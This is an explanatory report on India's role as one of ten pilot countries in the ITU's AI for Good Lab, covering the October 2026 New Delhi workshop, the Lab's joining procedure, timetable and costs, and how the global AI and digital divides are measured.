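# India as a pilot country for the ITU's AI for Good Lab

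## The October 2026 announcement and the organisations behind it

On 9 October 2026, India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, held a workshop in New Delhi on the AI for Good Lab. The Lab is an ITU programme that helps developing countries make policy on artificial intelligence (AI), train people to work with it, and set up shared computing facilities. The ITU launched it in Geneva in July 2026. India is one of its ten pilot countries, where the ITU already had trial activities for the Lab to build on.

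### The workshop

The event, titled "AI for Good Lab Workshop: From Strategy to Impact", was part of the India Mobile Congress, a large telecoms show. Jyotiraditya Scindia, India's communications minister, opened it. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, and Amit Agrawal, the secretary of the DoT and its most senior civil servant, took part in the discussions, along with researchers, company representatives and policy experts. The fullest account is *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. It quotes only the minister and mostly reports his speech.

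Scindia argued that people should judge AI by its use to ordinary citizens. *Digital Divide Must Not Become an AI Divide* (2026), a second report from the same day, in Open Magazine, gives his test as whether AI helps a farmer decide better, a doctor diagnose faster or a teacher reach a child. He also warned that the gap in internet access, which by his figure leaves nearly 2.2 billion people offline, could become a gap in AI. Much of the rest of the speech listed Indian achievements, including a national pool of more than 38,000 high-end processors and a platform for open datasets. Those come from India's own programmes, not the Lab. The main one, the IndiaAI Mission, predates the Lab by more than two years. The government approved it in March 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office.

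According to IANS, participants in the sessions discussed how to define a roadmap, which would cover how institutions take part, which sectors come first, and how countries of the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) pass on what they learn. They also reached a "shared understanding" of what the programme would require of an AI sandbox, a technical environment for trying out AI systems before real use. They wanted a sandbox that supports experiments and checks systems for fairness, robustness and safety.

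Discussing how to define a roadmap is an early stage of planning. IANS does not report that the participants finished a roadmap or that either organiser adopted one, and it gives no written list of sandbox requirements. Neither IANS nor Open Magazine mentions a signed agreement between India and the ITU, a budget for the Lab's work in India, a list of projects, or start and end dates. The figure of more than Rs 10,000 crore (over 100 billion rupees) in IANS's account is the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Some of the missing documents may well exist, since the ITU normally expects a government to confirm a budget by letter before the two announce a collaboration, and news reports of a ministerial speech could easily omit such a letter. But the published accounts establish only that the meeting took place on 9 October, who attended it, and that officials presented India there as a pilot country.

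### The ITU and AI for Good

The ITU dates from 1865 and has 194 member states. More than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations also belong to it. The agency says in *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) that it coordinates the worldwide use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets international technology standards. These standards are published technical specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together.

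The Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, directed by Seizo Onoe, supports the ITU's standards work and receives governments' requests to set up a Lab. This helps to explain why standards come up so often in a programme that appears to be about development. The ITU's *AI for Good Lab Concept Note* (2026) says that the Lab strengthens the agency's own capacity to meet demand for AI solutions that follow international standards. A country that builds its AI systems through the Lab would also become a user of ITU standards, so the agency has its own interest in the programme and is fairly open about it.

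The Lab takes its name from AI for Good, a wider ITU programme of summits, standards work and training on beneficial uses of AI that began in 2017. The ITU organises the programme with more than 50 other UN bodies, according to PR Newswire's *The ITU's AI for Good Lab launches to help developing economies* (2026), a press release from AI for Good. Its main event is a yearly summit in Geneva. The Swiss government co-convened the 2026 summit, which ran from 7 to 10 July, according to the Donor Platform, a network of development funders. The summit and a second ITU forum that week together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries.

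### The DoT and the India Mobile Congress

The DoT is the part of India's Ministry of Communications that deals with telephone and data networks, and its work already involves AI. Scindia pointed to Sanchar Saathi, a government service against phone fraud that uses AI and data analysis. According to IANS, he said it had helped cut off more than 7.14 crore (71.4 million) fraudulent mobile connections; Open Magazine gives the figure as around 7.2 crore "fraudulent or irregular" connections. Neither outlet says how many of these ordinary checks on subscriber records would have caught without AI. Scindia also said that the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the department's technical body, has written national standards on the fairness and robustness of AI systems and on reporting AI incidents, which is the part of the DoT's work closest to that of Jamoussi's bureau.

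The India Mobile Congress is a trade show run jointly by the DoT and the Cellular Operators Association of India. The first edition, in September 2017, focused on 5G and had about 2,000 delegates and 32,000 visitors. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched India's 5G services at the 2022 edition. The tenth edition ran from 7 to 10 October 2026 at Yashobhoomi, a convention centre in New Delhi. Organisers expected more than 150,000 attendees and over 120 sessions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Modi To Open India Mobile Congress* (2026).

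Because the government co-organises the show and the prime minister opens it, Open Magazine's *India Mobile Congress* (2026) describes it as a stage for policy announcements as well as products. Ministers go there to present what India has done and plans to do. A speech in this setting, including one at the workshop, is good evidence of the government's priorities but rather weak evidence of what it has contracted to deliver.

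### Compute, datasets and models

Officials describe the Lab in a few technical terms. An AI *model* is the part of a system that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. It has a mathematical structure and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the output for a given input. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error.

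The examples make up a *dataset*. Suppose a ministry wants a phone app that recognises crop disease. Its developers need photographs of leaves, each labelled with the disease it shows, and they need to hold some back from training to test the finished model. If all the photographs come from farms on another continent, with different crop varieties and pests, the model may do well in the test but badly in an Indian field. This is the practical reason the ITU emphasises datasets from local contexts.

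*Compute* means processing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images. They carry out many simple calculations at once, which training also requires. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Answering a single question with the finished model takes very little compute by comparison, but the total adds up when millions of people use it.

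With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the trained weights, though it may keep the training data and code private. Anyone with suitable machines can then run the model and adapt it by training it further on their own data, for instance in a language that the original developer neglected. With a closed model, users send their requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. Open-weight models appeal to countries with little compute because adapting an existing model usually takes far less processing, and so costs less, than training a new one. ITU writes in *AI ambition to action*, its article on the launch, that governments, companies, start-ups and universities could reuse locally adapted open-weight models "at lower cost", but it does not estimate how much lower.

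### The launch in Geneva

The same article dates the announcement at the AI for Good summit to 8 July 2026, while the caption under its group photograph reads "Launch of the AI for Good Lab initiative, Geneva, 7 July 2026". Both days fall within the summit. The ITU does not explain the difference, but a launch ceremony most likely took place the day before the public announcement.

The Lab has three pillars. The first is *AI readiness and policy*, in which the ITU helps a government assess what its country can already do with AI, find the gaps and draw up a strategy. The second, *AI skills development*, consists of courses, competitions and start-up programmes for groups from secondary-school pupils to regulators. The third, *public AI infrastructure*, gives a country's developers and officials shared access to compute, datasets, models and software tools through what the ITU calls the AI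 for Good Sandbox. The ITU intends the pillars to work both side by side and in sequence, with the training and infrastructure supplying what the assessment shows a country lacks.

Few of the Lab's components are new. The ITU writes in its concept note that the Lab "brings together the ITU AI related projects", and it assigns projects to each pillar by name. The skills pillar, for example, includes the AI Skills Coalition, which offers online courses; the Innovation Factory, a programme for start-ups; and a robotics competition for young people. According to the press release on PR Newswire, the Innovation Factory had already engaged over 200 start-ups from 88 countries. The Lab adds a common frame, with one request from a government, one contact person on each side and one plan that can draw on all of these projects. This is more modest than the building with researchers that the word "laboratory"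 might suggest, but it could be very useful to a small ministry that would otherwise deal with each project separately.

The launch was a minor part of a busy week. The text of the ITU's closing press release of 10 July does not mention the Lab. It covers the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting that UN member states had mandated, and a new commission on AI whose co-chairs include Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame.

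India's place in the programme was public from the beginning. The ITU's launch article names India among the countries whose Sandbox initiatives the Lab builds on, and the press release of 28 July lists it among "ten pilot countries". India had therefore held that status for at least ten weeks when IANS ran its October headline that India "partners as pilot country", which could suggest a new agreement. The workshop presented India's existing status to an Indian audience.

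### Earlier steps in India

By then, the DoT and the ITU had worked together on AI for more than a year. In May 2025, the ITU's New Delhi office and a DoT training academy held a four-day workshop on AI standards for telecoms, with participants from India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Maldives, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Four-Day Workshop on AI Standards for Telecom & ICTs Kicks Off* (2025). It was a specialist meeting, but it already had the regional character that Indian officials now claim for India's role in the Lab.

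The main step came on 10 October 2025, when the two organisations hosted the "AI for Good – Impact India" conference at the India Mobile Congress. Jamoussi opened it with Neeraj Mittal, then the telecom secretary. Mittal told the audience that alongside AI for good "we must also acknowledge AI for Bad", and named deepfakes, voice cloning and digital fraud, according to Navjeevan Express' *AI for Good Summit at IMC 2025 showcases India's leadership* (2025). Lokmat Times' *India hosts ITU's 'AI for Good Summit' at IMC 2025* reported that Jamoussi also spoke about misuse, data privacy and security weaknesses. The panels covered governance, cybersecurity and ethics. A year later the organisers had shifted their focus to skills, infrastructure and the spread of working systems, and treated safety mainly as something to check in the sandbox.

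Alongside the panels at the 2025 conference, the DoT and the ITU ran an Innovation Factory India, where start-ups showed systems for medical diagnosis, disaster management and telecoms. Young developers received awards for AI work on 5G networks. At the same Congress, the two organisations held a Robotics for Good Youth Challenge, which the ITU lists among its AI for Good stories. The Lab's skills pillar includes both the Innovation Factory and the youth robotics programme, so India had hosted versions of them nine months before the ITU named the Lab.

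India is a pilot country because of its sandbox work, the origin of which is harder to trace. Navjeevan Express does not mention a sandbox in its account of the 2025 conference. By July 2026 the ITU counted India among the countries with Sandbox initiatives, but it did not say when the Indian initiative began or what it had done.

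## What it means to be a pilot country

The ten pilot countries are Cameroon, Mozambique, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe in Africa; India, Nepal, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan in Asia; and Peru in Latin America. Each already had some activity in the AI for Good Sandbox when the ITU launched the Lab, and the Lab builds on that work. The public definition of a pilot country covers only what the country had started by July 2026 and includes no commitments about what it will do or receive afterwards.

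The ITU has used the term sparingly. It appears in the July press release, but not in the launch article or in the concept note, which describes how a country sets up a Lab. The launch article lists a regional body, the African Telecommunications Union, alongside the ten countries. The ITU does not explain in any of these texts how it came to work with these ten, or list any rights or duties that come with the status.

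Being a pilot country is therefore not the same as having a Lab. Any developing country can ask for a Lab, whether or not it is one of the ten pilot countries. One that wants the full programme would presumably have to ask too, although its earlier sandbox work might give it a head start.

### What changed in October 2026

The public record shows no change in India's formal status at the October workshop, although descriptions of its role became broader. In July the press release tied the word "pilot" to Sandbox activities, which belong to only one of the Lab's three pillars. In October Open Magazine described India as one of ten pilot countries taking part in the Lab as a whole. India's role may have widened, but the broader description is more likely a journalist's shorthand, since no ITU text records such a change.

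IANS wrote that India brings its model of shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as identity and payments) "to lead cross-regional learning" in the Global South. The ITU's July texts do not give any of the ten pilot countries a leading role, so for now this is an Indian ambition. India may well end up with such a role, given its size.

The talks on a roadmap and sandbox requirements are a better hint of progress than a joint event at the India Mobile Congress, because both topics resemble tasks that the ITU schedules for the early months of a Lab. The joint event does not imply a new agreement, since the DoT and the ITU also held one there in 2025.

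### How a country joins

A government that wants a Lab emails a formal letter of request to the director of the ITU's Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, through the country's usual contact for ITU business. In the letter, the government states its interest and nominates a national focal point, who will coordinate the project with the ITU.

The ITU replies with proposed activities for each phase and a list of what the country must supply. The list includes project staff, a steering committee, events that the country will organise, and an estimate of its voluntary contribution, the ITU's term for money that a country pays for a specific project on top of its regular dues. The ITU does not specify who should sit on the steering committee or what the committee may decide. That could matter in India, where the DoT deals with the ITU but a different ministry, Electronics and Information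 Technology, runs the IndiaAI Mission and its pool of processors.

The government then confirms in writing that it has a budget and will make the contribution. The ITU announces the collaboration only after receiving this confirmation. The contribution is "voluntary" in that no treaty obliges a country to pay it, but a country that wants a Lab can hardly avoid paying.

The concept note gives these steps in two different orders. Its description of the procedure puts the letter before the ITU's estimate. In its timetable, the letter comes in month 2 and already confirms the budget, after the ITU has explained the Lab and the two sides have written down which components the country wants. A government cannot confirm a sum before it has seen an estimate, so there are probably two letters, or one letter that follows informal talks. The ITU makes its announcement "upon confirmation of voluntary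 contribution received from country", which could mean that the funds have arrived or only that the government has promised them.

Because each country picks its own components, two Labs could look very different. One government might take only the online courses and the youth robotics programme, while another builds a sandbox for its health ministry.

### The ten-month timetable

The ITU divides the work into four phases over ten months. It numbers the months but gives no dates, so the last column below assumes, for illustration, that month 1 is October 2026.

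| Phase | Step | Month | Who leads | If month 1 were October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information gathering and exchange | Explaining the Lab; choosing components; drafting a budget and milestones | 1 | ITU | October 2026 |
| 1 | Formal letter, focal point, confirmed budget and contribution | 2 | Country | November 2026 |
| 1 | Public announcement; workshops with local institutions | 2 | ITU | November 2026 |
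| 1 | Online launch workshop; proposals for sandbox projects | 2–3 | Country, with ITU support for the proposals | November–December 2026 |
| 2. Setting up the components | Allocation of compute, datasets and tools | 3 | ITU | December 2026 |
| 2 | Training of trainers and sandbox users | 3–4 | ITU and country | December 2026–January 2027 |
| 2 | AI competitions; local chapters for start-ups and youth robotics | 4–6 | Country, with ITU support | January–March 2027 |
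| 3. Operations and implementation | Progress meetings every two weeks | 5–7 | ITU | February–April 2027 |
| 3 | Project work, hackathons, start-up support | 5–9 | ITU and country | February–June 2027 |
| 4. Project showcase | Presentation of results | 9 | Country | June 2027 |
| 4 | Talks on an extension and next year's plan | 10 | ITU | July 2027 |

On this calendar India would present its results in June 2027 and discuss an extension with the ITU in July. But no source gives the date of India's month 1, and an earlier month is a more natural guess than October, because the ITU schedules workshops with local institutions for month 2 and the requirements for sandbox projects for months 2 and 3. If the New Delhi workshop belonged to month 2, month 1 would have been September 2026 and the showcase would fall in May 2027. If the workshop belonged to month 3, the showcase would fall in April.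 The workshop may also have been an introduction to the Lab for an Indian audience, outside the timetable.

Ten months is short for the work involved. A team that receives compute and data in month 3 has about half a year to build something, test it under local conditions and show an effect. That is probably enough time to produce a new dataset, train a group of officials or build a working prototype, but hardly enough to find out whether farmers or patients are better off as a result. The ITU mentions datasets and skills among the things a country might show.

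The schedule also has no step for an outside evaluation, or for measuring conditions before the work begins. The country presents the impact of its own project, and a month later the ITU, whose staff helped carry it out, opens talks about continuing. Both sides would have reasons to describe the first year favourably.

### Who pays for what

The country bears most of the listed costs. It pays for workshops and hackathons, including room hire, remote participation, interpretation where needed, and coffee and lunch. It also pays for ITU staff's travel to these events and their time on the project, and buys any equipment the Lab needs. In return, the ITU "will help to provide" compute credits, which are prepaid allowances for using processors over the internet.

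The ITU publishes no amounts for any of this. Staff time may be the hardest item for a ministry to predict, since it depends on how many activities the country chooses and how much help it needs. The offer to help provide cloud credits is also vague. It could mean buying credits or asking a cloud company to donate them, and the ITU does not guarantee a quantity. *AI Ready* (2026), an ITU report on how to assess a country's ability to benefit from AI, provides a precedent. In that work, the ITU gave cloud credits only to selected projects.

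A country can also keep using a machine it owns after credits run out. In July the ITU said projects in the participating countries would develop local compute infrastructure. Under the concept note, the country would buy the equipment.

These terms are hardest on the countries that most need the help. A small ministry in a poor country faces the same list of costs as one in a rich country, and the ITU mentions no waiver or income-based scale. The ministry therefore has reason to choose the cheapest components, perhaps some online courses and a single hackathon, and leave out equipment. After the ten months, it could have trained people with nothing to work on once the credits are gone. It might also put off asking for a Lab.

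Outside money could ease the problem, and the concept note doesn't rule it out. Some programmes are far larger. Tanner reports in *AfDB and UNDP start deploying US$10b AI initiative for Africa* that the African Development Bank Group and the United Nations Development Programme have begun deploying a US$10 billion plan for AI adoption in Africa. The Lab's contribution would be much less of an obstacle for an African government that could draw on such funds.

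If each country pays for the ITU staff time it uses, the ITU can take on another Lab without cutting something else. But this also gives the ITU a reason to favour governments that can pay, to propose activities that need a lot of its staff, and to recommend an extension in month 10. There is no evidence that the ITU has acted on these incentives, and a country that pays has some power to resist them because it can decline to continue.

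Still, there is a good case for sharing costs. Member states' dues provide part of the ITU's regular income, so a free Lab for India would in effect take some money from poor countries such as Nepal and Zambia. A government that has to fund the project must also decide that it matters more than something else, and is more likely to assign staff to it and maintain the equipment. The rule that the money comes before the announcement should also discourage governments from launching Labs they have no means to run.

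Whether a country contributes depends on its wealth as well as its commitment, which weakens this argument. When the Emirates pays and Mozambique does not, the ITU learns very little about which is more serious. Scaling the contribution to national income would keep most of the benefits and remove much of the unfairness. The published terms seem reasonable for India, but much less so for the poorest of the ten countries.

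### Whether India has sent the letter

No public source shows that India has sent the letter of request, confirmed a budget for the Lab or made a voluntary contribution.

The ITU's public naming of India does not establish that India has confirmed its contribution. Under the procedure, the ITU announces a collaboration with a single country, covering the components that country has chosen, only after the country confirms its contribution. The July announcement instead named all ten countries together, based on sandbox work that came before the Lab. The October workshop might have been the kind of announcement the procedure describes, or have followed one, but neither IANS nor Open Magazine reports it that way.

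India may have sent a request even though none is public. Governments send these requests by email, and the procedure has no step for publishing them.

The DoT and the ITU signed a letter of intent on a related subject, digital twins, according to *DoT and ITU sign LoI to explore future ready infrastructure planning*. Digital twins are computer models of physical things, such as roads or cables, that engineers keep up to date with real data. The two bodies agreed to share lessons from the DoT's Sangam project and the ITU's Citiverse project, contribute to ITU standards, and set up sandbox environments for testing digital twin technology. These sandboxes may be the start of the work for which the ITU later counted India among the ten, but no source connects the two. The letter is not a request for a Lab and does not confirm a budget for one.

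### The legal weight of the status

Pilot status does not bind India to anything, as far as the published documents show. Governments did not have to sign or ratify anything to be on the ITU's list. The concept note is a planning document, in which the ITU writes that countries "would be expected" to cover certain costs. It includes no penalty for a country that stops halfway and no procedure for removing a country from the list. A later exchange of letters could create obligations, above all to pay an agreed sum, depending on how the letters are worded.

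Being a pilot country is separate from being a member of the ITU. A member state belongs to the organisation under its founding treaties, pays regular dues and votes on its decisions. All ten pilot countries are members, as most countries are. India also sits on the ITU Council, which oversees the agency between its main conferences and gives India a say in how the whole agency works. Member states re-elected India to the Council at their conference in Doha, according to IANS's *India re-elected to ITU Council at Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha* (2026). Governments also set the ITU's priorities for the next four years, which include stronger networks, wider internet access and progress on AI standards, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Pilot status gives a country no say in how the agency works and no special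 voice in setting its priorities.

A pilot country pays mainly for its own Lab, whereas a donor pays for work that benefits others. Supporting the ITU's AI work does not make a country a pilot. In *AI Ready* the ITU thanks Saudi Arabia and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for their support, but neither country is among the ten pilots. Saudi Arabia also launched a trial event with the ITU in Riyadh in 2024, where participants could bring their own data, models and tools. Lending experts to the ITU does not explain the list either, because the report's contributors include officials from India, Cameroon and Zimbabwe but also from Egypt and Bahrain, which are not pilots.

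Indian officials seem to want the role of regional hub most. The ITU says that the Lab will set up local and regional hubs with governments and its own regional offices, but it has not said where. India has some advantages, including the ITU's existing Area Office and Innovation Centre in New Delhi, which co-organised the May 2025 standards workshop, according to MEA Tech Watch. Other countries have ambitions too, and at the same workshop Bangladesh, which is not a pilot country, presented plans to lead on AI standards in the Global South, according to the ITU. Hosting a hub would require a separate decision, premises, staff and some agreement about which countries the hub serves.

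### India and the Emirates

The ITU says the Lab helps "developing and middle and low income countries". India fits that description as a middle-income country, but its AI capacity is far greater than that of most of the ten pilot countries. According to Scindia in Open Magazine, the IndiaAI Mission offers GPUs from its national pool at around Rs 65 an hour each. Running 100 of them nonstop for a week would cost about Rs 11 lakh (1.1 million rupees). Compute credits from the ITU might decide whether a project in Zambia happens at all, but in India they would add only a little to a large national supply. India also has a data platform, which held 7,541 datasets as of February 2026 according to PIB, so it needs less help from the ITU in gathering data.

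The Emirates is a harder case because it is a high-income country and does not need an introduction to AI. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model. According to the press release on PR Newswire, Falcon 180B was the highest-ranked open model in the world when it was released in 2023, and Ebtesam Almazrouei was one of its developers. Almazrouei now chairs the AI for Good Impact Initiative, the wider UN effort that the Lab belongs to.

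The ITU's description might be defensible under a broad meaning of "developing", since some international lists classify countries by region rather than income. AI for Good used a list of developed and developing regions for its 2024 summit, but said this was only for ticketing. The ITU has not published a list that governs who may have a Lab.

On the simplest, literal reading of the definition, the ten countries are on the list because they had sandbox activities, which a rich country can have as easily as a poor one. Pilot status therefore does not show whether a country has AI capacity. The ten may also receive different kinds of help. India and the United Arab Emirates could contribute models, money or expertise while other pilot countries mainly receive them, though the ITU has not assigned such roles.

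The difference in capacity affects what people can learn from the pilots. In India, the open question is whether a large national programme can gain anything from the ITU, such as common tests, links to international standards or partners abroad. In Mozambique or Zambia, it is whether a small team can build anything useful with borrowed compute and a tight budget. A successful project in India would be weak evidence that the same approach works in Zambia, because the Indian team could use processors, datasets and engineers that the Lab did not supply.

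## The AI gap and how it is measured

The AI gap is the difference between countries in their means to build, adapt and use AI. Developers in India, for example, have access to far more processors, data and trained colleagues than developers in Zambia. There is no agreed measure of the gap. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, the ITU (2025) uses "AI gap" and "AI divide" interchangeably when describing work that ranges from online courses to meetings of telecom regulators.

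The *digital divide*, an older and simpler idea, is the gap between people who use the internet and those who do not, both within countries and across them. In some countries, the gap in internet use between the most and least educated exceeds 60 percentage points, according to a chapter on connectivity by the ITU (2025).

The digital divide and the AI divide overlap, since a person without an internet connection cannot reach a chatbot. But a country could bring everyone online and still have no processors for training models and no datasets in its own languages. Its people would use AI built by foreign companies, on terms those companies set. A government could also buy thousands of GPUs while half its villages stay offline. Scindia's warning that the digital divide must not become an AI divide therefore applies better to the use of AI than to compute.

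### The parts of the gap

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists four foundations of AI: connectivity (including energy and devices), compute, "context" (locally relevant data and content), and "competency" (digital skills). A fuller account of the gap also has to include research funding and actual use of AI. The table lists common indicators, most of them from the World Bank's report and the ITU's *AI Ready*.

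| Part of the gap | What statisticians count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Internet users; people within reach of a mobile network; prices relative to income | Whether a connection is good enough for the task |
| Compute | GPUs, data centres, processing power per head | Processors that developers rent from abroad |
| Data and languages | Open and labelled datasets; the share collected locally; the share of online content in English | Whether the data suit local problems |
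| Money for research | Research spending as a share of the economy; public AI budgets; venture capital | What the money produced |
| Use | Visits to AI services; the share of firms that use AI | Whether users are better off |

Connectivity has by far the best statistics of the five. The ITU has collected them from governments for years, whereas most counts of compute and AI use are recent and come from companies or from researchers' estimates.

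### People offline and network coverage

About 2 billion people are offline in 2026, and 6.3 billion, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet. The ITU (2026) published these estimates on 3 November, a few weeks after the New Delhi workshop. Scindia's figure of nearly 2.2 billion offline matches the previous edition, the ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), the newest available when he spoke. The ITU has since lowered its 2025 estimate to 2.1 billion.

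The 2026 averages differ widely between richer and poorer countries:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% | 76% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% | 59% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% | 84% |

4G is more widespread than 5G, but its coverage is also lower in poor and rural areas. In 2025 it reached 93 per cent of the world's population, but only 56 per cent of people in low-income countries and 38 per cent of rural people in those countries.

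The ITU measures coverage by collecting reports from operators, regulators and ministries on how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. It measures internet use through household surveys, which are expensive and whose results can take two years or more to be published. It estimates the missing years with statistical models based on subscriptions, prices and national income. For the current year, it projects each country's figure from its own past growth and the growth of countries with similar levels of use. It then weights the figures by population, so India's counts for far more than Nepal's.

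The newest figures are estimates, and revisions to them can exceed a year's progress. The ITU first estimated that 2.6 billion people were offline in 2024, then lowered the figure to 2.3 billion a year later. That revision of 300 million is three times the reported fall in the number of people offline between 2025 and 2026. A World Bank overview still puts the share of the world's population online in 2024 at 68 per cent, while the ITU now puts it at 71 per cent.

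Comparisons between editions can also mislead. Reported internet use in low-income countries rose from 23 per cent in the 2025 edition to 32 per cent in the 2026 edition. At the 7.4 per cent annual growth the ITU had estimated for the least developed countries, a largely overlapping group, it would have reached only about 25 per cent. Most of the jump probably comes from new survey data or a change in which countries count as low-income. The urban figure fell from 85 to 82 per cent between the editions, which also suggests a change in the data, since a real decline of that size is unlikely.

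For AI, internet speed matters as well as access. Median speeds in 2024 were 143 megabits per second in high-income countries and below 25 in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. A text chatbot works well enough on a slow connection, but downloading a one-terabyte dataset would take almost four days at 25 megabits per second, compared with about 16 hours at 143.

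### The 55.56 per cent figure

In *AI Ready*, dated January 2026, the ITU puts global internet use at 55.56 per cent. If that were correct for 2025, more than 3.6 billion people would have been offline, but the ITU's own statistics give 2.2 billion.

Averaging over countries, so that Nepal counts as much as India, probably does not explain the figure of 55.56 per cent. If each of the ITU's 194 member states had the average internet use of its region in 2025, from 36 per cent in Africa to around 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas, the mean across countries would be about 73 per cent. This estimate is rough because the regional averages give more weight to populous countries, but it would have to be about 17 points too high for the explanation to hold.

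The 55.56 per cent figure fits better as an old number, since it would have been about right for 2019 or 2020. The ITU's 2025 statistics show that the number of internet users had grown by nearly 45 per cent since 2019, to 6 billion. That implies a little over 4.1 billion users in 2019, or about 53 per cent of the world's population at the time.

*AI Ready* gives the number without a year. It also puts internet use above 60 per cent in 57 per cent of countries and below 50 per cent in "nearly half", which adds up to more than 100 per cent of countries. Its mobile coverage figures, however, match the 2025 statistics exactly, so the ITU seems to have combined data from different years. The better figures are 74 per cent for 2025 and 76 per cent for 2026.

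### Compute, research money and use

The World Bank finds that high-income countries dominate compute, AI innovation and funding for start-ups. This shows which countries are ahead, but not how large the gap is for any one country. Income groups also hide differences between their members. In 2025 the World Bank classed China as an upper-middle-income country, so China's large computing industry and any computing industry in Peru counted towards the same middle-income total.

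Compute is harder to count than internet users. Most of it belongs to companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their numbers private. It can also be used in a different country from the one where it is located. If a developer in Lusaka rents GPUs in Ireland, they count toward Ireland's total when compute is measured by machines, but toward Zambia's when it is measured by use. The World Bank looks at capacity in each group of countries and also at American exports of cloud computing by destination, which capture some of this renting.

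AI use is spread more widely than these inputs. Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, generated more than 40 per cent of the traffic to OpenAI's ChatGPT in mid-2025, according to the overview of the World Bank report *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

The difference per person is still large. Middle-income countries have about three quarters of the world's population and high-income countries about a sixth. If nearly all the remaining traffic came from high-income countries, the average person there generated about six times as much traffic as the average person in a middle-income country. Excluding China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, lowers the ratio to about five. Traffic to one chatbot is a narrow measure of AI use, and the mid-2025 data are no longer recent.

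The World Bank describes AI adoption in low-income countries as very limited. Demand for AI workers is growing faster in middle-income countries than in rich ones. The World Bank reports that AI-related job advertisements rose by 16 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 11 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 2 per cent in high-income countries. Growth from a low base can still leave a wide gap in the number of jobs.

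### India's totals and figures per head

India has about 1.47 billion people, so its AI measures look strong as totals but weak per person. The totals below come from Scindia's speech, as IANS reported it. GitHub is a website where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like.

| Measure | India's total | Relative to population |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the national pool | More than 38,000 | About 26 per million people |
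| Budget of the IndiaAI Mission | More than Rs 10,000 crore | About Rs 70 per person |
| Open-source AI projects on GitHub with ten or more stars | About 5.2% of the world total | India has about 18% of the world's people |

A country's total number of GPUs is a better measure of its ability to train AI models than its number per million people. Zambia, with about 22 million people, would match India's 26 GPUs per million with fewer than 600. That would be too few to train a large model, whereas India could in principle assemble enough.

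The number of GPUs per person is more informative for everyday use. If 10 million farmers and 10 million patients query a model each morning, their requests compete for the same processors, so a country with more people needs more processors. The national pool excludes GPUs that Indian companies own or rent elsewhere, so it understates what the country can use. Even so, 26 GPUs per million people is a small supply for a government that wants AI to reach every citizen.

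The same problem arises with connectivity, since India could have a respectable percentage of its people online and still have one of the largest offline populations in the world. In 2025, 77 per cent of people in the Asia-Pacific region were online. At that rate, India would have had nearly 340 million people offline, about as many as live in the United States.

India's position on data and languages is the hardest to measure with a single number. It has thousands of open datasets, but its constitution lists 22 languages, and many people speak languages outside that list. A developer can't learn much from the total number of datasets about whether there is enough recorded speech in, say, Santali to train a voice assistant. Research funding of Rs 70 per person is less than one US dollar, although this figure excludes private investment and other public budgets.

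India can truthfully present itself as a major AI country when it offers to lead others, and as a developing country with large unmet needs when it asks for support. Scindia's speech, given at a trade show, mostly used totals. An exception was India's rank in AI skills, a relative measure on which he put the country first in the world.

### Whether "Global South" names one group

The term Global South, which largely replaced "Third World", is more political than geographical. India lies entirely north of the equator, as do Cameroon, Nepal, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, four of the other nine pilot countries.

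The ITU and the World Bank report the figures in this section by region, income group and categories such as the least developed countries or small island states, rather than for a single "Global South". Internet use varies widely among the regions that term groups together. In 2025 it was 36 per cent in Africa, 70 per cent in the Arab States and 77 per cent in Asia-Pacific. The gap between Africa and Asia-Pacific is far larger than the gap between Asia-Pacific and Europe.

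Countries and regions also rank differently depending on the measure. In the ITU's region for the Commonwealth of Independent States, which includes Uzbekistan, around 90 per cent of people were online in 2025 but only 8 per cent were within reach of 5G, a lower share than in Africa. The ITU's *AI Ready* lists the share of people with digital skills as 2 per cent in Malawi and 75 per cent in Malaysia, where it is higher than in France or Italy.

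Countries in "the Global South" do not all lack the same things in AI. A plan for the whole group would have to suit both the Emirates, which can train large models, and Mozambique, where the more urgent problem may be an affordable internet connection. There is still a case for keeping the term, because most of these countries import their AI systems, have little say over how foreign companies design them, and may bargain better together.

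### Which shortage matters most

The World Bank stresses shortages of both compute, which it calls the "new electricity" of the AI era, and connectivity, which it calls the "indispensable baseline".

Those who put compute first can point out that nobody can train or adapt a model without it, however good the data and the engineers. It is also the most concentrated input and among the most expensive. A country that rents all its compute pays in foreign currency and depends on companies that can raise prices or withdraw the service. Public programmes such as India's GPU pool respond to this problem. In *AI Ready*, the ITU argues that cloud credits let teams process local data and test models quickly. This is plausible, but the ITU does not compare these teams with similar ones that had no credits.

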